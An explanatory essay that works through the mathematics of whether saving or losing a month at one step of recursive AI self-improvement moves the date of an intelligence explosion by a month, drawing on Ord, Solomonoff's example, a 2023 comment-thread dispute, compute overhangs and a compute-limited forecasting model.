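# Does speeding up each generation of AI bring the intelligence explosion forward?

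## The sequence of AI generations and the question it raises

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capabilities soon go far beyond human level. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reprints the passage, which ends by calling the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

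For an intelligence explosion, each new machine has to design a better one, a repetition Good did not spell out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds this step implicit in Good's passage and writes it out as a sequence in which AI 1 creates AI 2, AI 2 creates AI 3, and so on, each better than the last at building a successor. Good also gave no durations in that passage, and his argument works whether a round of design takes a week or ten years.

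The sequence can also begin before any machine surpasses everyone. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. On that definition, the sequence has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces a gradual handover of work from people to AI inside one AI company. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents for the first Claude model themselves. Later they copied short snippets from chatbots, then had agents edit whole files. By 2026, agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The last step, in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?".

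If somebody shortens one of these steps by a month, does the explosion come a month sooner? The answer matters a good deal in late 2026. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he meets is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether developers should deliberately slow down or pause to stop it from setting off an explosion. A month's pause today gives people an extra month to prepare if it delays the explosion by a month, but very little extra time if development later makes up the lost month on its own. The answer also matters to anyone who hopes to get the benefits of advanced AI sooner by speeding up the next model.

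### Generation time, endpoint and pass-through

A generation is one step in the sequence, from one AI system to the more capable system it helps to build. The generation time is the calendar time that step takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time one trip around the feedback loop takes. If $t_n$ is the date on which step $n$ finishes, counted from the start of the sequence, then the generation time of that step is

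$$T_n = t_n - t_{n-1}$$

and the finishing date is the sum of all the generation times up to that point:

$$t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

In an invented example, AI 1 is ready on 1 January 2027. It helps build AI 2 in 12 months, AI 2 helps build AI 3 in 8 months, and the next two steps take 6 months and 4 months. The four steps take 30 months in total, so AI 5 is ready on 1 July 2029.

Suppose AI 5 is the first system to reach some very high level of capability that we fixed in advance. The endpoint is the date on which AI reaches that level, here 1 July 2029, and we use it to mark the explosion. Pass-through is the time by which the endpoint moves, divided by the time saved or lost at an earlier step. Say the developers finish AI 2 in 11 months instead of 12. If AI 5 then arrives on 1 June 2029, pass-through is 1. If it arrives in mid-June, pass-through is about 0.5. If it still arrives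 on 1 July, pass-through is 0, because the month saved was lost at later steps. If it arrives on 1 May, pass-through is 2.

Ord concedes that some feedback loops have no clear, separate generations, and the loops differ in length. Redesigning the software scaffold around a model takes seconds, designing a better way of training one takes months, and finding a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. For the loop that runs through software alone, Forethought took the main delay to be training a new leading model, which it put at about three months in 2025. New chip designs take many months to reach data centres, and new chip factories take years. Some of the problems with the month-for-month claim come from oversimplifying this process as a chain of separate generations.

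The endpoint is a fixed level of capability, although many curves in the literature go to infinity. Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the AI researchers run on those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and after four years the computers in the model are infinitely fast. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Generation times probably cannot shrink towards zero, and capability probably has a ceiling, so the model must stop being accurate before the four years are up. But reaching a fixed level does not require infinite speed. Ten doublings make the computers 1,024 times faster, and in Solomonoff's sequence the tenth doubling finishes about a day and a half before the four-year mark.

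There is a further reason to leave infinity out of the definition. Ord proves that if generation times never fall below some minimum, however small, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how large the improvement in each generation. An explosion defined by infinity would then have no date at all, in just the cases that Ord finds most realistic. A fixed level has a date in any sequence that gets that far. (A sequence that stalls on the way has no endpoint, and it makes no sense to ask how far the endpoint moved.)

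### The claim

The month-for-month claim is that the endpoint comes one month earlier if any one step before it takes a month less, provided that the step still ends with the same system and all else is the same. If the step takes a month longer, the endpoint comes one month later. Pass-through is therefore 1 for every step.

The claim concerns only the difference between the two histories, not when the endpoint comes. Someone who expects the explosion in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both accept the claim.

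This argument has no clear originator. It is implicit in any account that treats AI development as a sequence of systems. It also follows easily from Ord's sum of generation times, since shortening one generation shortens the total by the same amount if the others stay the same. Ord, who is interested in the shape of the growth, does not draw this conclusion. A similar argument appeared in February 2023, but it concerned a growth curve that was not divided into generations.

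### Reasons to expect something else

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, prompted the question. It urged people working on AI safety not to advance AI capabilities in the process. It argued partly that early gains compound, so a slight increase in progress now can bring catastrophe significantly earlier. A graph showed two exponential curves, one slightly above the other, and the higher curve reached the line marking the first lethal AI much sooner. In the terms used here, pass-through would be well above 1.

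Several readers objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. One measured the graph and found that the "small" increase was about a doubling of progress, all at once. This reader pointed out that if such a jump gets you to the line in 10 years instead of 15, the jump itself was worth 5 years of progress. Another reader wrote, "Exponentials are memoryless." If you move an exponential ahead to where it would have been a year from now, every later milestone comes exactly one year earlier.

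It is worth doing the sum, because the compounding view has something right in it. Let capability grow as $C(t) = C_0 e^{kt}$. It reaches a level $C^*$ at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k} \ln\frac{C^*}{C_0}$$

so doubling the starting value $C_0$ takes $\frac{\ln 2}{k}$ off the date, which is one doubling time. Say capability doubles every 8 months and the endpoint lies at 64 times today's level. That is six doublings, or 48 months. A discovery that doubles capability overnight leaves five doublings, or 40 months. The gap in capability between the two histories does grow, from 1 unit on the first day to 32 units at month 40. The gap in time is 8 months on the first day and 8 months at the end. What compounds is the capability.

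Conjecture's side replied that the graph was only a reminder that compounding exists, and that a large intervention can look small from the bottom of the curve. Their example was a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows to about $12 billion after ten years at 20% a year. This is a fair warning that people can misjudge the size of their impact, but it doesn't show that a month saved turns into more than a month. One critic suggested that early gains might count for more on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens until it is vertical, and said that somebody ought to work out the numbers.

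A different intuition is that pass-through is close to zero because later AI will do so much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that by 2030 AI will match the best human experts in every field. Neither concludes that present work is unimportant, but a reader might. If research will soon go ten times as fast, future systems will do a month of today's work in three days, and a gain of three days may seem too small to matter.

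This reasoning is correct for work that can wait. A side project that nobody needs until the fast systems exist should probably be left to them. But the fast systems can't do the research needed to create them, so losing a month on that research delays them by a month. The month-for-month claim depends on whether most of today's research is of this kind, which is an open question.

The remaining rival view is also that pass-through is near zero, but because progress follows a trend and returns to it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a version of this among the reasons people give for not bothering to slow down, namely that speeding up progress now might force later progress to be correspondingly slower. Suppose AI 2 comes a month early, but the developers cannot train AI 3 until a new data centre opens. If the data centre opens on the same day either way, AI 3 comes no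 sooner. Something like this happens whenever research has to wait for chips, power, money or trained people that won't arrive any earlier. I think this is the strongest of the three rival views, since it conflicts with a premise of the claim, that the later steps keep their lengths when their starting dates move.

### What "accelerate" can mean

Much of the disagreement is about what "accelerates" means. When people say that a discovery, a product or a company "accelerates AI", they may mean any of several changes, which move the endpoint by different amounts even in the same simple chain.

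In the narrowest case, one step finishes early and nothing else about the world is different. For example, the developers of AI 2 might avoid a failed training run and finish the same system in 11 months instead of 12. The month-for-month claim is about this case, in which the invented chain ends on 1 June 2029 instead of 1 July.

A one-off jump in capability is harder to count because it has to be converted into time. Commenters in 2023 had a sensible rule for this, which was to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Suppose a trick puts AI 2, on the day it is finished, halfway to AI 3. If progress within a step is even, the trick saves 4 months of an 8-month step. A trick that puts AI 4 halfway to AI 5 saves only 2 months, because that step would have taken 4. On a plain exponential, the same proportional jump saves the same amount of time whenever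 it happens, but in a chain that speeds up, an early jump saves more months than a late one. Once the jump has been converted, the months saved count one for one, like any others.

The rate of research can also rise permanently. If developers get a tool that cuts every step by a tenth, from the first onwards, the steps take 10.8, 7.2, 5.4 and 3.6 months, 27 in all, and the endpoint comes 3 months earlier. The tool saves 1.2 months in the first step and 1.8 months in the later steps, where it is still in use. An observer who looked only at the first step would compare its 1.2 months with the 3 months at the end and wrongly conclude that early savings multiply by 2.5. I suspect that much of the appeal of the compounding view comes from cases like this, where somebody credits the first step with savings made in later ones.

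Even a lasting rise in research speed may not speed up progress by the same amount. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, notes that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not supply by itself, and doubts that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would have built the atomic bomb in half the time. A tool that doubles the speed of research work may therefore shorten a generation by much less than half. Working out how far the tool moves the endpoint requires knowing how many months it takes off each generation, which the speed of research alone does not determine.

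## Why a month saved at any step is a month saved at the end

### Adding up the steps

Once we know how many months somebody has saved, we can find how far the endpoint moves by adding up the generation times. Suppose the developers shorten step $k$ by $s$ months, and every other step keeps its length. The last step, number $N$, then finishes at

$$t_N' = T_1 + \dots + (T_k - s) + \dots + T_N = t_N - s$$

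The developers saved $s$ months and the endpoint came $s$ months earlier, so pass-through is $s/s = 1$. This does not depend on $k$, so it makes no difference whether they saved the time at the first step or the last.

AI 2 works on AI 3 only until AI 3 is ready. If AI 2 arrives a month early, AI 3 is ready a month early too, so AI 2 gets no extra time to help with research. In the invented chain of 12, 8, 6 and 4 months, AI 2 spends 8 months on AI 3 whether it starts in December or in January. AI 3 and AI 4 likewise get no extra time before the endpoint.

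The size of the improvements doesn't appear in the sum, and it doesn't matter whether the steps get shorter, stay the same or get longer. A floor on generation times, which by Ord's theorem rules out infinite capability, doesn't change the result either. Savings at different steps add, so a month saved at step 1 and a month saved at step 3 bring the end forward by two months. The lengths don't have to be known in advance. If the length of each later step is partly a matter of luck, but the odds are the same whenever the step starts, a month saved now moves the whole range of possible finishing dates one month earlier.

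### The same result on a smooth curve

Most models of an intelligence explosion have no steps. They treat capability as a quantity $A$ that grows smoothly, at a speed that depends on how high it already is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

Here $f(A)$ is the speed of progress at each level of capability. If $f(A) = kA$, for instance, growth is exponential.

Ord works out how long such a process takes to reach a given level. If progress runs at $f(A)$ units a month, a small gain $dA$ takes $dA/f(A)$ months. Adding up all the small gains between the starting level $A_0$ and the level $A^*$ that marks the endpoint gives

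$$t(A^*) = \int_{A_0}^{A^*} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Ord uses this integral to find out which processes reach infinity in a finite time, but it also answers the question about the saved month. Pick any level $A_1$ on the way up and split the integral there:

$$t(A^*) = \int_{A_0}^{A_1} \frac{dA}{f(A)} + \int_{A_1}^{A^*} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Suppose people reach $A_1$ a month early. As long as the speed of progress at each level doesn't depend on the date, the integral from $A_1$ to $A^*$ has the same value as before, so getting from one to the other takes just as long. People therefore reach $A^*$, and every level in between, a month early too.

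The argument works for any $f$ that stays above zero on the way to the endpoint. Ord's paper ends with a table of growth laws, from extremely slow logarithmic growth through exponential growth to curves that become vertical at a finite time. In all of them the speed of progress depends only on the level reached, so saving a month at any step moves the rest of the curve one month earlier.

The scale we use to measure capability doesn't matter either. Ord finds no agreement on what $A$ should represent, and gives the example of Elo, the chess rating system. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same chess programs can improve linearly on one scale and exponentially on the other. Changing the scale changes $f$ and the shape of the curve, as well as what counts as a "doubling", but not the date on which a program first plays at a given standard or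 how many months someone brings that date forward.

### Months and percentages

In Solomonoff's example, as Ord gives it, the doublings of computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, for a total of 4 years. The table shows two ways of speeding this up. The researchers either finish the first doubling three months early or shorten every doubling by a tenth.

| Doubling | Length in years | Finished at | Finished at, with 3 months off the first | Finished at, with a tenth off each |
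|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.375 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 3.875 | 3.625 | 3.4875 |
| All | 4 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

Cutting three months from the first doubling moves every later date three months earlier, so the sequence ends at 3.75 years instead of 4. Cutting a tenth from every doubling saves 0.4 years in all. Half of that comes from the first doubling, since a tenth of 2 years is 0.2 years.

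A month saved on any doubling brings the end forward by a month, but the later doublings have few months to save. To save three months, the researchers would have to take an eighth off the first doubling, a quarter off the second or half off the third. The fourth takes only three months, so they would have to finish it instantly. All the doublings after the fourth take three months together, so making them all instantaneous would bring the end forward by only as much as taking an eighth off the first.

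Equal percentages count according to the length of the step. If the researchers cut step $k$ by a fraction $p$, the total falls by the fraction

$$p \times \frac{T_k}{t_N}$$

In Solomonoff's example, 10% off the first doubling takes 5% off the total, and 10% off the second takes 2.5% off.

Early progress is worth more in one sense. When a sequence speeds up, the early steps are the longest, so shortening a step by a given percentage saves the most time if it is done early. The saving is larger because the step is longer, not because early savings grow later on. If the steps of the invented chain ran in the opposite order, taking 4, 6, 8 and 12 months, cutting a tenth off the last step would save three times as much time as cutting a tenth off the first.

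Whether to count a saving in months or as a percentage depends on its cause. Avoiding a training failure saves the same number of weeks at any step, while a better tool probably saves a percentage of the step's length, and so saves more time on a long step than on a short one.

### One-off jumps in capability

A discovery can also raise capability all at once, from $A$ to some higher level $A'$. The developers then skip the part of the curve between the two levels, and the time saved is

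$$\int_{A}^{A'} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Under exponential growth, this comes to one doubling time for every doubling, whatever the starting level.

Solomonoff's example works differently. If $A$ is the speed of the computers, with $A = 1$ at the start and time measured in years, the smooth version is $f(A) = A^2/4$. One factor of $A$ is there because a given percentage improvement is a bigger gain on a faster computer, and the other because the researchers themselves run faster. A jump from $A$ to $2A$ then saves

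$$\int_{A}^{2A} \frac{4}{A^2}\, dA = \frac{2}{A} \text{ years}$$

A sudden doubling of computer speed saves 2 years at the start, but only half a year once the computers are four times as fast. If capability grows in a straight line instead, later doublings save more time. When going from 1 unit to 2 takes 2 years, a jump from 4 units to 8 saves 8 years.

The initial saving from a doubling varies, but it doesn't grow after the jump in any of these cases. In Solomonoff's example, a doubling on the first day puts the researchers 2 years ahead, and they are still 2 years ahead at the end.

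All this assumes that research benefits from the whole jump straight away. A thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay about feedback in technology, helps show why it might not. The essay asks how much Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would slow if engineers at the chipmaker Intel could use only computers from 1998. It then asks how much faster Moore's law would go if those engineers received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run the machines but learn nothing from 2018 about how to build them. The engineers would have the later tools without the knowledge gained in between. They would still have to work out how to make each new generation of chips, so they would not be a full 20 years ahead.

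Time lags reduce the saving as well. Ord mentions a version of the smooth model in which the speed of progress depends on the capability of AI some time ago, to allow for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A(t - T))$$

Suppose capability doubles every 8 months, the lag $T$ is also 8 months, and a discovery doubles capability overnight, from 1 unit to 2. For the next 8 months, research still depends on what AI could do before the discovery, so it adds the same 1 unit it would have added anyway, and capability reaches 3 units. If the discovery had moved everything forward by 8 months, capability would have reached 4. In the long run, capability settles at about 1.6 times what it would have been without the discovery, which brings a distant endpoint forward by about 5.4 months.

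The rule from 2023 is to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Here it gives 8 months, which is too high by almost half. The rule is exact only if the jump brings everything that matters for later research, including tools, know-how and half-finished projects, to where it would have been 8 months later. A sudden improvement in a single model probably doesn't do that, so the rule is best treated as an upper estimate for discoveries of this kind.

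### The 2023 dispute over compounding

With these results, we can return to the argument over the graph in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, wanted equations and numbers. He estimated that the "small" increase in the graph equaled the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time left before the catastrophe. He thought an effect that large would require something like a training method that reached GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computing power.

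Shah's main objection was that if capabilities follow $dC/dt = kC$, "there is nothing to be gained by thinking about compounding". He was right about this exponential curve, and his point also holds for any other curve of the form $dA/dt = f(A)$, including the hyperbolic ones for which another critic thought the compounding view might still hold.

Suppose one history of Solomonoff's example runs three months ahead of another. The lead stays at three months throughout, but the gap in computer speed grows. The leading history's computers are 9% faster after one year, twice as fast after three and a half years, and many times as fast shortly before the end. This growing gap makes a hyperbolic curve look as if it should behave differently.

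The reader who had measured the graph suggested that it would be more realistic to compress one part of the curve, or to skip ahead along it, so that "a small shift early on leads to an equally small shift later". This is the sideways shift that follows from the integral. For an exponential, raising the curve by a constant factor is equivalent to sliding it sideways, and on a logarithmic scale the two curves in Conjecture's graph would be parallel lines. But drawing the change as a rise makes it harder to see how many years it saves.

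The post's authors replied that adding more equations would not be a good use of their time, because nobody has a detailed enough model of progress. Shah asked why their example of the extra $2 billion of investment used dollars when the graph had shown something else, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount later.

Suppose that investment in AI stands at $10 billion and grows by 20% a year. A discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion takes it to $12 billion, a level it would otherwise have reached a year later. After ten years, investment is about $74 billion with the discovery and $62 billion without it. The gap has grown from $2 billion to $12 billion, but investment is still one year ahead. If the discovery comes ten years later instead, an extra $2 billion on top of $62 billion puts investment only about two months ahead.

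So the authors were right that $2 billion now does more than $2 billion later, because it is a fifth of today's total investment and only about a thirtieth of the later total. But a discovery that added a fifth to investment would save a year at either date. The example therefore doesn't support what the graph seemed to show, that a small saving of time now turns into a large one.

The post also said that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. That doesn't help the case for early gains, because skipping a doubling saves more time later on the curve. If the ceiling is 100 units and capability initially doubles every 8 months, a jump from 1 unit to 2 saves 8.1 months. A jump from 40 to 80 saves almost 21, because the curve starts to flatten in that range.

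Further down the thread, Conjecture argued more convincingly that the earlier investment arrives, the sooner its large effects follow. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture believed that the method had stayed within a small circle for a few years, and that once it was public, it made models more impressive and attracted attention and investment.

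This is true, but it is mostly compatible with a pass-through of 1. If investors put in money because AI has reached a certain level, they would have put in the same amount had AI reached that level later. Their reaction is already part of $f(A)$, and it comes forward by the same number of months as everything else. Pass-through goes above 1 only if the early discovery attracts money that would otherwise have come at a higher level of capability, or never. That could happen if, for example, a striking demonstration set off a race between companies that a less striking one would not have started.

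Another commenter doubted that chain-of-thought prompting had been held back at all. They thought that the method caught on when models became good enough to use it, that the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines. This disagreement is about how many months there were to save, which can't be worked out from a formula.

### What the derivations assume

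Both derivations assume that each step can start only after the previous one ends. This is never quite true in a real laboratory, where work on several future models goes on at the same time. Suppose the developers need both AI 2, which takes 12 months, and a collection of training data, which takes 14 months, before they can train AI 3. If they work on both at once, finishing AI 2 in 11 months saves no time, because they still have to wait for the data.

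A month saved at one step is a month saved at the end only if the later steps take the same time whenever they start. The comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* describe an extreme exception. Suppose powerful AI is certain to arrive in ten years, and you have a button that makes five years of research happen at once. After you press it, there is no progress for five years, and then research resumes on its old track. AI is far ahead of schedule for most of those five years, but powerful AI still arrives in ten years.

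Milder exceptions are more likely. Say that for every month by which step $j$ starts early, it takes an extra fraction $c_j$ of a month. A month gained at step $k$ has then shrunk by the endpoint to

$$(1 - c_{k+1})(1 - c_{k+2}) \cdots (1 - c_N)$$

Here multiplication does apply, and it shrinks the saving. If a quarter of the remaining gain is lost at each step, only about 42% of the month is left after three more steps. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher in the thread, guessed that a year's gain in how good AI looks would bring overall timelines forward by only half a year, because other things that drive progress also take time.

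A little evidence points the other way. A commenter from AI Impacts described early, unpublished work that compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, an underlying trend depends only on the date, so we can infer little about later progress from a large advance. In the other, advances come at random and build on one another, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. We should expect this if pass-through is close to 1, because progress then doesn't slow down to let the trend catch up. But the data were few and probably incomplete, and the researchers had done no rigorous statistics. The trends were also mostly exponential, and the work doesn't show what happens when AI does the research.

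A month saved at one step is saved at the end only if the later steps take as long as they would have otherwise. Suppose the developers finish AI 2 a month early by cutting its training short, which makes it a slightly worse research assistant. If AI 3 then takes 9 months instead of 8, the saving is gone. Likewise, a delay can be partly made up if researchers use the time to find a better method. The smooth model makes a stronger assumption than the sum of steps, because a single number $A$ has to contain everything that affects the speed of later research. Two companies with equally capable models would have to progress at the same speed from then on, even if they had different staff, data and computers. They almost certainly wouldn't, but the model may still be a fair approximation for the field as a whole.

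The last assumption is that AI reaches the endpoint. In the smooth model, $f(A)$ has to stay above zero at every level up to $A^*$. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop growth before $A^*$. The training data may lack information that some skills require, the best possible neural network may fall far short of what the same computing power could achieve, and the starting AI may have limitations that stall the process early. If the ceiling is below $A^*$, a month saved brings AI to the ceiling a month sooner, but AI never reaches the endpoint.

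We can't tell from present growth whether such a ceiling exists. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on how $f$ behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. Someone who gives AI a 70% chance of ever reaching $A^*$ can therefore fully accept the month-for-month claim but apply it only to that 70% of cases.

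## Chips, money and skills that grow with the calendar

In the invented chain, developers who avoid a failed training run finish AI 2 on 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. AI 2 is as good a research assistant in December as it would have been in January. But in December the data centre due to open in January is still under construction, its chips haven't arrived, and some of next year's researchers are still writing their theses. Work on AI 3 starts a month early with less equipment and fewer people, so it will probably take longer than the planned 8 months.

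Chips, power, money and trained people are outside inputs: research needs them, and they grow with the calendar and not with AI progress alone. A shortage of chips slows down research as well as the final training run, because researchers often have to try an idea at scale to find out whether it works. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past improvements in algorithms and found that the largest ones took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks chips, spending and other trends in AI.)

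### How much of a saved month survives

To put outside inputs into the smooth model, multiply the speed of progress by a factor $g(t)$ that depends only on the date:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g(t)\, f(A)$$

Here $f(A)$ is still the speed that goes with each level of capability. If new chips let the same researchers, with the same AI, work twice as fast, $g$ doubles. Suppose AI reaches level $A_1$ on date $s$ and the endpoint level $A^*$ on date $t^*$. Dividing by $f(A)$ and integrating gives

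$$\int_{A_1}^{A^*} \frac{dA}{f(A)} = \int_s^{t^*} g(t)\, dt$$

The left side is the amount of work still to do, which is the same whenever the work starts. The right side is the work that researchers get through between the two dates, at a pace of $g(t)$. If they reach $A_1$ a short time $\delta$ early, they can do an extra $g(s)\,\delta$ of work at the start. This spares them the same amount of work at the end, where they would have finished it in a time of $\delta \times g(s)/g(t^*)$. Therefore

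$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{g(s)}{g(t^*)}$$

The growth law $f$ helps to determine when the endpoint comes, but for a given endpoint date, pass-through again doesn't depend on it. Pass-through depends only on how much outside inputs grow between $s$ and the endpoint. If they don't grow, pass-through is 1, as in the simple chain. If researchers can do nothing until a data centre opens, $g(s)$ is zero and so is pass-through. Pass-through can also exceed 1 if outside inputs shrink. For example, if a financial crash halves $g$ before the endpoint, a month saved before the crash brings the endpoint forward by two months.

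Suppose hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024. Suppose also that research speed is proportional to the square root of hardware, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. If the endpoint is two years away, hardware grows 6.25-fold by then and research speed 2.5-fold. Pass-through is therefore 1/2.5, or 0.4, so a month saved today brings the endpoint forward by about 12 days.

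The square root is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. Pass-through would be 0.16 if research speed rose in proportion to hardware, and 0.63 if it rose with the fourth root of hardware.

In the invented chain, 18 months remain after AI 2. With the same growth in hardware, a 30-day lead at AI 2 shrinks to 22 days by AI 3, 18 days by AI 4 and 15 days by AI 5. The developers lose about a quarter of their lead during the 8-month step and a seventh during the 4-month step, because fewer new chips arrive in 4 months.

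So the effect of saving a month now depends on when it is saved. A month saved on the last step of this chain brings the explosion forward by almost a full month, while a month saved on the first step brings it forward by about half a month. On these numbers, pass-through is about 0.8 if the explosion is six months away and 0.1 if it is five years away, unless the supply of chips itself responds to progress.

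### Resuming or catching up after a delay

A delay works the same way in reverse. If developers lose a month two years before the endpoint while the chip factories keep running, the endpoint comes only 12 days later, because the developers then have more chips at every level of capability than they would have had without the delay. This unused potential is an overhang. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more computing power. On this definition, the size of an overhang is how many factors of ten they could scale up by.

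Stein-Perlman compares two simplified models of a pause in larger training runs. In the first, labs return to an underlying curve of progress when the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays all later progress by a year. Pass-through is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

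Answering one of his questions would help to locate it. How much weaker than GPT-4 would a model have been if somebody had done a training run of the same size in 2018? If it would have been only slightly weaker, chips were the main thing missing in 2018, and a lab with a stockpile of chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been far weaker, most of the progress since then came from know-how, which doesn't grow during a pause unless people keep doing research.

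His simplest reason to doubt a full catch-up is that labs learn from experience. A very large training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. He also thinks some ways of slowing AI, such as raising the cost of computing power or slowing the spread of ideas, create no overhang. This fits the formula, since making chips scarcer lowers $g$ itself and leaves no spare chips.

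In 2023, Christiano guessed that each year gained now would bring the intelligence explosion forward by half a year, which lies between the two models' estimates. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he listed other processes that drive progress: rising investment, better chips, people training up in the field, other kinds of AI research, and companies building products. He argued that more impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year for each year gained, because they also need time. He estimated that research on AI capabilities accounts for less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines.

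Christiano also thought that if somebody had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010, the world might have reached the AI of early 2023 in about 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five, because progress that actually took about three years would have taken about eight. Christiano offered no data for either estimate. He called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now means slower progress later, but treated the size of the effect as an open question.

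Christiano expected the effect to differ between kinds of research. Discovering a prompting trick early probably saves little time at the end, because the trick needs no factory or long training and people could find it quickly later. By the same reasoning, time saved on something with a long lead time, such as a chip factory, should matter more.

In the preliminary check by AI Impacts, progress did not seem to slow down after a large advance, which counts against a trend fixed by the date. The commenter's best guess was a model the team had not tried, in which researchers gradually use up a limited pool of advances. The team left it out because progress in its data was not slowing down. The check also had thin data and lacked rigorous statistics, and the team picked its two hypotheses only because many people seemed to believe them and they looked easy to check.

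The result is still informative if it holds up. A technology can follow an exponential trend because progress feeds on itself, or because growing inputs just make up for the increasing difficulty of further gains. In the second case, progress should slow after a big advance, because the next gains are harder and inputs have not yet grown to match. With the hardware growth assumed above, an advance worth a year of progress would lower the growth rate by 37% at first. Good data on AI ought to show a drop that large. In most older technologies, though, inputs probably grew much more slowly than AI chips do now, so the slowdown would have been smaller, and a small data set could easily hide it.

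### A model in which chips set the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what happens if chips are the only limit on research. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for research and training also grew exponentially.

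In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, here written $Q$:

$$Y = F(QC)$$

The algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of computing power $E$:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive. A higher $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as the algorithms improve. The equation does not include labour, human or AI. Whitfill and his co-authors therefore assume that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion, and they accept that their forecasts hold only until such an explosion begins.

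If computing power grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $Q$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If $Q$ grew any faster, ideas would get harder to find faster than the experiments multiplied, and $Q$ would slow down again. Assuming that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the authors arrive at

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of } (C + E)$$

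where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since the time horizon and computing power both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, they infer that $\gamma$ was constant. It follows that halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They tested whether $\gamma$ is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for all 30 data points accounted for about 91% of the variation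 within the groups. This rose to 95% after a correction for the Llama models, which Meta had trained on the same amount of text whatever their size.

The estimated slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon a little less than three times as long. The line fits fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of computing power, but it may bend downwards at the top of that range. The authors did not consider the evidence decisive, because of this possible bend and because they had only two families.

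The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030, as reported in the press, in which growth slows from about 2028. It assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, AI agents reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, they reach the one-month horizon 7 years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

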